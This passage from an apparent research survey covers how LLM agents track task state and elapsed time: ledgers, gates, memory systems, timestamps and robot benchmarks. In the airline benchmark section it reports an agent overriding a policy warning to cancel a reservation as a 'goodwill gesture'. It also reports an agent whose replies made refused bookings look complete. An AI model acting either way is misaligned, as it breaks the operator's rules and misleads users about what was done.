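Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status guides a model's behaviour more strongly than reading one. Their experiment with retrieved memories fits this idea. They gave the agent its full transcript along with either exact copies of the five past exchanges most similar to the new request or short statements of fact from Mem0, a program that extracts and rewrites memories. The agent succeeded on 67% of ten-step projects with the exact exchanges and 43% with Mem0. It never repeated a step when the retrieved exchanges included its original booking,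 but often did when Mem0 had reworded the booking.

However, the ledger's advantage almost disappears if we don't count booking lines inside refusals. The ledger then scored 81% and the checklist 79% on ten-step projects, and 80% and 77% on the longer ones. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from how the agents worded their refusals, so the result is weak evidence that agents follow their own notes better. The agent also sometimes ignored its ledger. In 44 of the 46 repeats that Zhang and colleagues examined, the ledger already listed the step as DONE.

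Searching through old messages could not replace either kind of list. When the retrieved memories replaced the transcript, the agent completed at most 2% of the projects, mostly because it failed to carry out steps the user had asked for.

### When the record or the matching is wrong

A gate is less reliable when its record contains errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly changing entries in the program's record. With less than one error per project on average, strict success with the gate fell from 98% to 72%, and with six or seven errors it fell to 6%. The most damaging error was marking a step DONE when the agent hadn't done it. The agent failed in all 12 projects where this was the only error. The program usually didn't have to refuse anything, because the agent obeyed the instruction not to redo the step.

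Matching a request to the right step was another weak point. A different model reworded the user's requests, for instance changing "place the main equipment order" to "the major equipment acquisition". Qwen3-235B matched about 98% of the relevant messages correctly, but one wrong match is enough to fail a project. The percentages below come from 64 of the 15-step projects.

| Condition | Original wording | New wording |
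|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41 | 50 |
| Checklist | 62 | 61 |
| Instruction | 92 | 58 |
| Gate | 100 | 78 |

When the agent had the transcript or the checklist, it interpreted the request itself and usually handled the new wording. The instruction, however, gave the wrong step with no sign of doubt, and the agent followed it. A program could reduce this risk by showing the user which step it has chosen and asking them when it can't find a match.

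A correct record can also leave room for mistakes. Suppose the user asks the agent to store the white mug, which is still dirty. The gate would refuse, but the agent could wash the mug without being asked and then store it, and the gate would allow both actions. Qwen3.6-35B did this in the tool version. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't requested raised its success rate from 88% to 96%, although with 50 projects that difference could be due to chance.

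The user may also not notice a refusal. In one set of runs with Qwen3.6-35B, the agent didn't learn that a booking had been refused until the next turn, so its replies made 70 of 86 refused bookings look complete. Telling the agent about the refusal before it replied removed the problem.

On ten-step projects, the instruction and the gate used about 5% fewer tokens than the transcript, not counting the short matching calls, because the agent's replies were shorter. The checklist used 39% more tokens than the transcript because a copy of the list stayed in the transcript at every turn.

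### Airline bookings and a simulated week

Zhang and colleagues also tried the approach on two benchmarks built by other researchers. In the airline part of τ²-bench, simulated customers ask an agent to change or cancel their bookings. The agent has the airline's policy in its prompt, but the booking software doesn't check all the rules. Qwen3-235B turned the policy into 16 rules that a program could check against the database. The table shows the model's results without reasoning, over 100 runs per condition.

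| What happens with the rules | Runs passed (%) | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 | 26 |
| The program shows what they imply next to the booking data | 52 | 4 |
| The program blocks a forbidden change once but allows a second attempt | 49 | 8 |
| The program refuses forbidden changes | 54 | 0 |

The gate raised success by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26. The three treatments' success rates are too close to rank, but the treatments differ in how many forbidden changes got through. In one run, the program warned the agent that a reservation didn't qualify for cancellation. The agent cancelled it on the second attempt as a "goodwill gesture", because a colleague had supposedly promised the customer that it could be cancelled.

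The same gate made little difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. Without the gate, this model attempted an action that broke a rule in 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of Qwen3.6-35B's harmful mistakes were wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight or payment method, which the rules couldn't detect. The benchmark is a better test of enforcing a policy than of tracking progress, because its rules depend mostly on the current bookings rather than on which steps the agent has completed.

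In PM-Bench, the agent must carry out 81 planned tasks at the right moments during a simulated week. At each of the 80 steps, it reads a short scene and picks the due tasks from a menu. Some tasks are due when something happens in the scene, while others depend on the time or on information the agent has to look up. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent misses due tasks or picks tasks that aren't due. The agent's own model compiles the task record from the messages, listing each task with the condition that should trigger it.

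| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-written ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that refuses tasks the model judges not to be due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Showing the record worked best for Qwen3-235B and tied with the instruction for Qwen3.6-35B. It also beat the self-written ledger, which is the opposite of the office result. For Qwen3.6-35B, the gate that judged whether tasks were due did worse than the plain transcript. These results are averages of four runs through the same simulated week, so they may not hold for other scenarios.

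Whether an airline customer may cancel depends on facts in a database, such as the cabin class and the booking time, but whether a PM-Bench task is due often depends on how someone interprets a scene. For PM-Bench, the program therefore has to rely on a model's judgment, and the gate enforces that judgment even when it is wrong. When Qwen3.6-35B did this job, it recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate refused about 21 or 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

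PM-Bench also removes finished tasks from the menu, so there are no repeats for the gate to prevent. In the kitchen, a program could safely stop an agent from washing a clean mug again. "Clear the mugs away when the guests have finished" would be harder to enforce, because the program would have to judge from the conversation whether they had.

### Stages written by hand

Other agent designs differ in how strongly their records constrain the agent. Zhang and colleagues group ordinary ReAct agents with the transcript condition and most memory systems with the checklist. They group workflow engines, the software companies use to run fixed business processes, with the gate.

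The system in *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closest to the instruction condition. A person divides a type of task into stages and writes a prompt for each one. For a database question, the stages are looking at the tables, writing a query and checking the answer, with a separate stage for errors. A program moves the agent between stages by checking for text such as an error message or by prompting a model. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out its stage from the history, although the history stays in its prompt.

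On ALFWorld, GPT-3.5's average success rate was 83.3% with StateFlow, compared with 55.5% with ReAct. On tasks with two objects of the same kind, the rates were 62.7% and 41.2%. StateFlow also reduced the cost from $6.60 to $2.60, mainly because it replaced one long prompt with examples with a short prompt for the current stage. Wu and colleagues converted every method's output to the most similar valid command, so differences in wording don't explain the gain.

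The instructions for each stage may still account for some of StateFlow's improvement. On database questions, GPT-3.5 answered 50.7% correctly with the original ReAct prompt, 57.7% when Wu and colleagues rewrote the examples to follow the better order of steps, and 63.7% with StateFlow. So the order of steps accounted for about half of the improvement. Removing the stage for looking at the tables lowered StateFlow's score to 57.8%, while removing the checking stage lowered it to 62.3%.

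Someone has to know the right stages in advance. This is reasonable for ALFWorld's six types of task but harder for a project that a user describes and then changes. *StateSkill-Agent* (2026) uses a similar structure for reusable skills, with separate guidance for each stage of a task.

### Replacing the history with a state

Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026), in *SKILL.state*, remove the history and leave the agent with a structured record that it updates itself. At each step the model sees the instructions, the record $\Sigma_t$ and the latest observation. It reasons, then writes an action and a set of changes $\Delta\Sigma_t$. A program checks the changes and merges them into the record,

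$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t \oplus \Delta\Sigma_t,$$

and discards the reasoning. The symbol $\oplus$ means that new values replace old ones and that the model can delete entries. The program rejects badly formed changes, but it doesn't block actions that conflict with the record. In this respect the system resembles the self-written ledger, without a transcript to fall back on.

Badhe and colleagues compared it with a plain transcript, a running summary plus the last three steps, and the structured record combined with the full transcript. All the agents used Gemini 3 Flash. The first two rows show the percentage of correct actions or completed requests, and the others the percentage of tasks solved.

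| Test | Transcript | Summary | Record and transcript | Record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 200 steps | 74 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Software repository, 100 steps | 53 | 57 | 63 | 78 |
| Computer security puzzles | 43.2 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 54.2 |
| Retail customer service | 48.2 | 29.9 | 51.7 | 58.3 |
| Airline customer service | 21.8 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 32.4 |

The last two columns are the most useful to compare because both agents have a structured record. Removing the transcript improved every result in the table except the one for the software repository at 25 steps, where the agent with both the record and the transcript did better (94% against 88%). In the warehouse, removing it also reduced total tokens over 200 steps from 5 million to 122,000.

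In a 100-step warehouse test, the agent with the record got 94% of the actions right. A short prompt without the record wasn't enough. An agent that saw only its most recent turns got 18% right, and one with a short summary got 52%. A warehouse suits this method because a list of what is on each shelf contains almost everything the agent needs to know. But all four designs failed when an order was cancelled and the agent wasn't told.

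Smaller models had more trouble keeping the record. Gemma 4 31B scored 42% in the 100-step warehouse test, and 68% of its errors came from accidentally dropping or overwriting entries. The agent had no transcript from which to recover them. Badhe and colleagues also point out that the agent can lose an observation whose importance becomes clear only later, as with the cancellation fee in the hotel example.

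### Checking the record and going back

*Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGE, a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its record. MAGE stores every action and observation in a tree. In the prompt, it replaces each finished part of the task with a summary. A model checks the summary against the original steps and the task. If it finds a mistake, MAGE goes back to the end of an earlier part and starts a new branch, with a note about what went wrong. The failed steps stay in storage but no longer appear in the current history.

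This makes the check stronger than a warning, because the agent stops building on the rejected work. But the check depends on a model's judgement, as the weaker gate in PM-Bench did. Going back in the record also doesn't necessarily undo anything in the environment. If the agent has put a dirty mug in the cabinet, it still has to take the mug out.

Chen and colleagues tested MAGE with Qwen3.6-27B on MemoryArena, where later parts of a task depend on earlier ones. In its shopping tasks, for example, each product has to go with those the agent has already bought. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

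| Task | Full history | MAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Group travel | 5.2 | 15.2 |
| Web search | 48.4 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| Physics | 65.0 | 65.0 |

MAGE also used 55.1% fewer tokens than the full history. The six systems that retrieved old information by similarity to the current request scored only 11% to 21% on shopping. One of them retrieved the details of an earlier product but not those of the agent's last purchase, so the agent chose an incompatible item. Zhang and colleagues saw the same weakness when they replaced the transcript with retrieved memories.

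Both the check and the ability to go back seem to have helped. Success fell to 32.7% on shopping and 10.0% on travel without the check, and to 35.3% and 10.0% without the ability to go back. In the travel tasks, returning to an earlier point corrected about two-thirds of the errors.

### To-do lists and progress files

Many coding agents keep a to-do list, a simple form of the self-written ledger. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the instructions for one such tool. The agent must make a list before starting any job of about three or more steps. It must keep exactly one item "in progress", mark each item complete as soon as it finishes it, and add new items as it discovers them. The surrounding software shows the list to the model before every turn and reminds the agent to make one if it hasn't.

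These instructions address some of the failures in earlier examples. An agent that sees "save the new price" as its current item may be less likely to reduce the price again. But the agent marks its own work as complete, without the receipts that the task-state machine requires. The web agent in the earlier example waited for search results because its plan wrongly listed the click on "Go" as done. It could make the same mistake with this tool.

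*CP-Agent* (2025) reports disappointing results from a controlled test of a to-do tool. Its agent writes programs that describe a puzzle or planning problem for a solver. The agent attempted each problem three times with the tool and three times without it. On easy problems, the tool added one success and raised the average number of tokens from 15,000 to 44,000. On hard problems, successes fell from 52 out of 60 without the tool to 45 with it.

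The drop on hard problems could be due to chance, and the tool helped with three problems the agent had previously failed. The test is also weak evidence about long coding jobs. Its agent could see all its earlier work in the prompt, so it needed a list less than an agent that has lost part of its history. The list also stayed where the agent had written it in the transcript, while the coding tool above shows the list to the model at every turn.

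A progress file is a similar record that lasts from one session to the next. The agent writes down what it has finished and what remains, then reads the file at the start of a later session. In the experiments with DeepSeek V4 Flash on deleting old reasoning, the agent had less work to redo if it had saved its conclusions in code, a file or a tool's output. This is some indirect support for progress files, but the experiments didn't compare agents with and without one. A progress file can also go out of date if someone changes the project between sessions. A coding agent could check whether the items marked as finished are still done by running the tests again at the start of a session.

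## Order of events and elapsed time

A line such as "all tests pass" in a progress file is more useful if the agent also knows when someone wrote it and what has changed since. Most of the records described so far cover what is true or what is done. Several researchers have proposed giving agents explicit information about time as well, in forms like these:

| Form | In the mug errand | What it makes explicit |
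|---|---|---|
| Step number | "Step 14: you put the blue mug in cabinet 4" | Order, and time counted in steps |
| Event label | "Event after command 14: your flatmate opened cabinet 4" | Which action an event followed |
| Timestamp | "10:42: you put the white mug in to soak" | Order and clock time |
| Stated elapsed time | "11 minutes have passed since your last message" | Clock time, with the subtraction already done |
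| Memory indexed by time | A store of events that the agent can search by step or date | When older events happened |
| Order check | A warning if the agent claims it stored the mug before washing it, and the record has the reverse | Contradictions |

A complete transcript lists events in order, so step numbers and event labels only restate what a careful reader could work out. But unless other software writes the clock time into the prompt, the agent can't determine whether the user's latest message came ten seconds or a week after the previous one.

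### Marking past, present and future

*Time-Stamped Language Model* (Rajaby Faghihi and Kordjamshidi, 2021) marks the order of events for a model that reads descriptions of processes. In one text, roots absorb water from the soil, the water flows to the leaf, light and carbon dioxide enter the leaf, and the three combine into a mixture that forms sugar. The answer to "Where is the water?" is the soil before the process starts, then the root, then the leaf. After the fourth step, there is no water left. But if the model reads the same text and question each time, nothing in its input indicates that the answer should change.

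They therefore gave every word or part of a word $w$ a number that depends on the step $i$ in question:

$$\tau_i(w) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w \text{ belongs to the question} \\ 1 & \text{if } w \text{ belongs to a step before } i \\ 2 & \text{if } w \text{ belongs to step } i \\ 3 & \text{if } w \text{ belongs to a later step.} \end{cases}$$

The model converts this number into a vector and adds it to its usual representation of the word. On ProPara, a collection of 488 such texts, the model reached an F1 score of 68.6 out of 100, while the best earlier system in the comparison reached 65.5. On separate development data, removing the markers lowered the model's score from 73.5 to 48.5.

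That drop overstates the value of marking order, because the markers were also the model's only way to identify which step the question was about. Without them, it couldn't give different answers for different steps. Agents usually don't have this problem because they know they are being asked about the present.

The method also relies on reading ahead, which an agent in the middle of a task cannot do. In another text, pressure builds up in one step, and "the resulting volcano" appears only in the next. The annotators placed the volcano's creation in the earlier step, but a reader can work that out only from the later step.

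### A three-part proposal for agents

Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *It's High Time*, survey research on answering questions about time, and in an appendix they sketch what an agent would need. They argue that current agents have trouble with expressions such as "last Tuesday" and lose their reference points over long conversations. They propose adding three components to a language model:

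- a lasting memory that stores events and the state of the conversation by time
- a timeline tracker that keeps reference points up to date
- a check that compares each new reply with the stored times.

Suppose a user asks on Monday for the mugs to be clean by "tomorrow". The memory stores the request with Monday's date, and the tracker converts "tomorrow" to Tuesday. If the user returns on Wednesday, the check should stop the agent from replying that it still has a day left.

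A change to one date can affect others. If the user has asked for a photo of the cabinet "the day after" the deadline and then moves the deadline to Thursday, the photo is now due on Friday. Piryani and colleagues describe the general problem of updating a chain of related facts after such a change, and think current systems often fail at it. They point to existing methods for building or checking timelines, but combining these methods in one agent is still an open problem.

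### Labelling events in the file-lock task

The file-lock task in *Computation, Not Memory* is the most direct test of order labels. In this task, a background job announces which lock it has flipped but not the lock's resulting state. Qwen3-8B's mistakes after reasoning all involved locks that had flipped before, so Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with an old one.

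They added a label such as "Event after command 4" to every announcement, and a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that each announcement was a separate event that had happened exactly once. The labels didn't show whether a file was locked or how many times its lock had flipped.

In 75 cases where the file was newly locked, labels reduced Qwen3-8B's attempts to move it from 26 to 13. In another 75 cases, where the flip unlocked the file, correct moves rose from 16 to 26, so the labels didn't just make the agent more cautious. The drop in unsafe moves came entirely from episodes where the same lock had flipped before. In the cases that improved, the model's reasoning typically listed both flips and concluded that the file was locked again.

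These results are for an agent that reasoned before acting. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, the labels had no clear effect. They also changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved a newly locked file even without them. The labels seem to have helped one model avoid mistakes in its reasoning.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With the original wording, the same 75 cases produced 21 unsafe moves in an earlier run and 26 in this one, because long reasoning varies from run to run. The labels and the extra sentence were also added at the same time, so the sentence may account for some of the improvement.

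### What happened how many steps later

An agent may also need to recall something by its position in the run, such as where it was four steps after picking up a lamp. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent play a game and then questions it about its own run. Its text version uses 15 Jericho adventures. A program writes about 80 questions per run and computes the answers from the game's records.

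Two types of question depend on order or on counting steps. The "multi-hop" questions in the text games ask what the agent did or saw, where it was, or what its score was a given number of steps after some event. The "temporal" questions ask whether one event came before another, how many steps passed before the agent got the same item again, or how long it stayed in one place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for multi-hop questions and then for temporal ones. LangMem and A-MEM, like Mem0, store memories outside the prompt and retrieve some of them for each question.

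| What the agent answers from | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its run, in the prompt | 35.7 / 54.1 | 26.0 / 53.2 | 32.7 / 64.7 |
| Mem0 | 8.7 / 53.5 | 5.8 / 40.7 | 5.0 / 50.8 |
| LangMem | 33.0 / 70.1 | 29.7 / 55.5 | 17.9 / 57.6 |
| A-MEM | 34.6 / 62.7 | 27.2 / 58.2 | 28.1 / 53.1 |

Even with the run in the prompt, no model answered much more than a third of the multi-hop questions correctly. One question was what the agent did two steps after its reasoning first mentioned the word "out". The word appeared at step 79, while the agent was looking for a way out of a maze, and at step 81 the agent went north. But the agent couldn't trace this sequence from the selection of steps it was using to answer, so it replied that the question had no answer.

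The temporal questions are easier to guess because three of the five kinds have yes-or-no answers. Guessing on those alone would score about 30% if the kinds were equally common. People who had played the games answered 49% of the temporal questions correctly from memory, but only 10% of the multi-hop ones. When they could consult the record, with a minute per question, they answered 76% of the temporal questions and 59% of the multi-hop ones correctly.

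Li and colleagues argue that compressing a run into memories blurs the order of its steps. The three memory systems lowered Qwen3-32B's temporal accuracy by 7.1 to 13.9 points. On LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, external memory raised temporal accuracy by 16.7 to 34.9 points, perhaps because those answers depend on separate facts that a search can find. GPT-5.1 also improved by 16 points on the game questions with LangMem, so compression doesn't always hurt. Each agent answered questions about its own run, so differences between the questions may explain some of the differences in accuracy. Li and colleagues did not compare records with and without step numbers, so their results don't establish whether the numbers help.

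### Temporal memory inside a larger agent

*STMA* (Lei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent one memory for time and another for space. The temporal memory keeps every action and observation in order, and a language model summarises it into completed actions, current goals and useful observations. The system uses this summary to build a map of relations, such as which room is west of the kitchen, and replaces outdated ones. A planner uses both memories to propose several actions at once. Before each action, a critic checks whether it still makes sense.

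The STMA agent was tested on 32 cooking tasks in TextWorld, a program that generates text games. The agent has to find the kitchen, read a recipe, collect the ingredients and prepare them with the right utensils. With Qwen2.5-72B, STMA completed 23 tasks, compared with 10 for ReAct and 13 for Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes itself lessons from failed attempts. With GPT-4o, STMA also completed 23, while ReAct and Reflexion each completed 19.

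Lei and colleagues then removed parts of the Qwen2.5-72B agent:

| Version of STMA | Tasks completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 23 |
| Planner and critic read the raw history instead of its summary | 18 |
| System builds the map from the raw history instead of its summary | 14 |
| No spatial memory | 18 |
| No critic | 18 |
| Neither memory | 0 |

The zero is unsurprising, because an agent with no memory can't remember the recipe. None of these versions removes only the temporal memory. Replacing the summary with the raw history comes closest, but the raw history still lists every event in order. The loss of five tasks therefore reflects the value of a summary rather than of information about order. Much of what STMA calls temporal memory is also a record of task progress. The spatial results show that an explicit record can hurt performance, since the agent did worse with a map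 built from the raw history than with no map.

### Deciding whether to look again

To judge whether an old observation is still reliable, an agent needs to know how much time has passed as well as the order of events. When a user asks for a share price and then asks whether it is above $50, the agent can reuse its earlier result if three seconds have passed, but it should look up the price again if three hours have passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built a test called TicToc around this decision in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*.

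TicToc has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each ends with a question that the agent can answer either from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again. Every conversation comes in three versions, which differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The average waits depend on how quickly the facts change:

| Speed of change | Example | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
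|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool in each version. Cheng and colleagues discarded the versions where the judges were unsure or divided, which left 1,112 where people wanted a new call and 1,904 where they wanted a direct answer. The "right" decision is therefore the one people preferred, whether or not the information had in fact changed. The score is

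$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of wanted calls made} + \text{share of unwanted calls avoided}),$$

so an agent that always calls a tool, or never does, scores 50%.

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. Without timestamps, the best scored just over 55%. No model could have done well, because the three versions of each conversation looked identical and the only clue was the conversation's subject. When every message began with the date and time, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%.

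Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, including when people wanted a direct answer. Cheng and colleagues also tried adding the elapsed time itself, such as "2 minutes passed". A few models improved by another 1 to 4 points, but most improved no further, so the difficulty wasn't mainly in subtracting one timestamp from another.

Part of the problem seems to be that the models don't take elapsed time into account. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and reasoning barely improved their scores. Models also called tools more often in conversations with more messages, even when the waits were similar. They may have been using the number of messages to estimate elapsed time, which would fail if a user sent ten messages in a minute or came back to a short conversation after a month.

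Some models didn't follow their own conclusions. In 25% of all cases, Qwen3-1.7B decided in its reasoning to answer directly but then called a tool. These cases accounted for 61% of its unwanted calls. In the Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters, this happened in about 2% of cases.

### Prompting and training for elapsed time

A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect. Detailed rules, with examples of when to call a tool after different waits, substantially improved o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the other models.

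Training was more effective. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give a preferred response than a rejected one. They adjusted the method so that clear cases counted for more. If $S$ is the judges' average rating, from 0 for "answer directly" to 3 for "call a tool", the model learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - |S - 1.5|\big).$$

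Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and each $r$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. When the judges all agreed, $|S - 1.5|$ was 1.5, so the model had to separate the two responses by a wide margin.

They trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved substantially. Because the test scenarios were new, the models can't simply have memorised which facts change quickly. However, the waits came from the same few ranges in training and testing, so a model could have learned that three seconds is short and three months is long without learning how to judge a wait of two weeks.

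Most of the models didn't use timestamps well when making this decision, though training taught some small models to do so. This suggests that adding timestamps to an agent's prompt may not be enough, at least for models of that generation.

### Tasks with timers

In TicToc the agent makes one decision after a wait. In a kitchen, it also has to plan around waits that it starts itself. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotouille*, built a cooking simulator where some actions take effect only after a delay. If an agent starts such an action at step $i$ and the delay is $d$ steps, the time left at step $x$ is

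$$h(x) = d - (x - i).$$

When this reaches zero, the simulator adds the result, such as "the patty is cooked", to the state of the kitchen.

Suppose a patty takes three steps to cook and a lettuce needs three cuts. If the agent starts the patty at step 5, it can cut the lettuce at steps 6, 7 and 8. At step 8 the timer reads $3 - (8 - 5) = 0$, so both ingredients are ready. If it instead cuts the lettuce at steps 5, 6 and 7 and starts the patty at step 8, it has nothing to do until step 11. The four actions are the same in both cases, but the second order takes three more steps.

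In a simulated cooking task, a patty is on the stove at steps 6 and 8 but is cooked only at step 8. An agent that knows only where the patty is can't tell these moments apart. It has to remember when the patty started cooking or check whether the simulator lists it as cooked. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that agents sometimes assumed any meat on a stove was cooked.

A ReAct agent using GPT-4o attempted 100 tasks without delays and 100 with them. A run counted as a success if the agent finished within 1.5 times the smallest possible number of steps. The agent succeeded on 47% of the tasks without delays and 11% of those with delays. About 55% of its successes without delays took the fewest possible steps, compared with 9% of those with delays, partly because the agent stood waiting while food cooked.

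The gap between 47% and 11% doesn't measure how well the agent tracks time, because the tasks with delays also involve stoves, fryers and sinks, and 53% of the failures on them came from breaking a rule that each station can hold only one item. However, the agent succeeded more often when it started the slow jobs first, in 16% of those runs compared with 6% of the others. Its prompt contained only its latest thought and action and the current state, so it couldn't look back to see when it had turned on the stove.

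### Delays over weeks and months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents stay coherent over long periods. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is very simple, but the agent's performance often deteriorates over a long run. Elapsed time matters because the agent can't sell stock that is still on order. An agent that mistakes an order for a delivery will expect to sell drinks it doesn't have, and one that forgets the order may buy the same drinks twice.

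A vending business can also lose money through bad prices or poor product choices, so its final balance, like a success rate, doesn't show whether the agent lost track of time. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending agents, describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, and an "Arena" where several agents each run one machine and compete with each other.

### Which forms have their own tests

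Researchers have tested event labels, timestamps and stated elapsed time by adding them to prompts that otherwise stayed nearly the same. Researchers have also tested the past, present and future markers by removing them, but from a reading model that couldn't do its task without them. EMemBench and STMA include step numbers and time-ordered memories only as parts of larger set-ups, and ScrambleToolBench combines its countdowns with deadlines and resets. A simple test of elapsed time in Robotouille would be to run the same agent on the same recipes with and without the remaining cooking time in its prompt.

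## Agents that see, and robots

The cooking agent in Robotouille read a description of its kitchen that included whether the patty was cooked. A robot has to judge that from camera images, so it can misread the scene as well as lose track of what it has done. In the mug errand, a robot might wash the blue mug a second time because it has no record of the first wash or because it mistakes a shadow in the clean mug for a coffee stain, and someone watching couldn't tell which mistake it had made.

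A camera also doesn't solve the problem of identical views, such as the one from the middle of the room in that errand.

### Checking milestones in the camera image

*One Step at a Time* (Song, Kil and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-TRACK, a task tracker for agents in ALFRED, a set of household tasks in a 3D simulator. ALFWorld is a text version of the same tasks. An ALFRED task takes about 50 actions and comes with written instructions for each step. Agents given all the instructions still skipped steps or wandered around after finishing one.

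M-TRACK turns each instruction into a milestone, a (type, target) pair. "Turn to the left and face the toilet" becomes (navigation, toilet), and an instruction to pick up the soap becomes (interaction, soap). A small language model extracts these pairs, and an object detector looks for the target in the camera image. The agent has reached a navigation milestone when the target is in view and within 1.5 metres. For an interaction milestone, the agent must also act on the target.

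The agent sees only the overall goal and the instruction for its current step. When it reaches the milestone, M-TRACK gives it the next instruction. M-TRACK also blocks some mistakes, so if the milestone is a fork and the agent reaches for a sponge, the agent has to choose another action.

In rooms that were not in the training data, M-TRACK raised the success rate of one agent from 8.7% to 13.3% and that of a stronger one from 12.2% to 16.3%. Song and colleagues tested variants of the tracker with the stronger agent on a separate set of 821 tasks:

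| How the agent learns that a step is finished | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| It has to work this out itself | 10.4 |
| A trained classifier answers yes or no | 14.9 |
| M-TRACK checks after each action | 17.1 |
| M-TRACK also checks before each interaction | 17.3 |
| M-TRACK checks in advance, with the true milestones | 24.4 |

Looking for a named object worked better than using a classifier to detect whether the step was finished. Blocking wrong actions in advance let the agent complete only two more tasks. Even when given the true milestones, the agent failed three-quarters of the tasks, so knowing the current step was not enough to complete most of them.

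M-TRACK also can't check an instruction such as "turn around twice" from the image, because the view is the same after one turn as after two. It would need a record of the agent's actions.

### Changing the plan after looking

Newer agents use vision-language models, which process images as well as text. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft Research, tests whether such agents can change a plan when they see something unexpected. It has 108 tasks in simulated kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. A "find" command puts the agent in front of an object, and the simulator handles the grasping, so the agent mainly has to decide what to do next.

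In one task, the agent has to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. If the mug is dirty at the start, the agent has to wash it before filling it. The sink may contain food or a wine bottle that the agent has to take out first. At every turn the agent writes a complete plan, but the simulator carries out only the first step.

The agent's prompt contains images from before and after its last action, a list of past actions marked as successes or failures, its previous plan, and notes it wrote to itself on the previous turn. Tupini and colleagues removed some of these one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Agents without images still had a list of the objects in the room, but no description of the objects' condition.

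| Model | Full prompt | No images | No previous image | No notes | No success or failure marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 36.1 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 35.2 | 78.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3 | 25.0 | – | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 64.8 | 61.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 13.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 26.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6 | 8.3 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 23.1 |
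| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 4.2 | 18.3 | 29.9 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

Images more than doubled the success rate of the seven strongest models. Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V did better with the notes, while GPT-4o, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4 did better without them. Some of these differences were only three or four tasks.

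Tupini and colleagues conclude that the previous image helps agents notice what has changed, but four of the eight models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did slightly better without it. The success and failure marks mattered more to Kimi-K2.5, whose score fell by 13.6 points without them. The marks can make up for poor perception, because it is hard to see in these images whether a toaster is on.

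GPT-4o's score rose from 23.4% to 41.2% when it was told why each action had failed, although Kimi-K2.5's fell slightly. With these explanations and no images, Qwen3-VL solved 38.3% of the tasks, more than it solved with images and simple marks. Including an explanation of every failure in a benchmark can therefore make it harder to tell how poorly an agent sees.

### Misreading the scene and losing one's place

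What it is holding is one of the easiest things for an agent to track in a text game. This is harder in AsgardBench's simulator, where a held object floats at the bottom of the image and can look as if it is resting on a table. Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand over the image to show that the object was being held. Without the hand, every model did worse, and GLM-4.6V's score fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. One model concluded that the coffee mug it was holding was on the dining table.

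In another error of perception, GPT-4o mistook reflections for flames and concluded that a pan was on fire. In a different run, an agent tried to drink from a mug five times, although its list of actions marked every attempt as failed. The mug was apparently empty, since the agent later planned to fill it. The agent may have misjudged what was in the mug at first, but by the fifth attempt it was also ignoring an accurate record.

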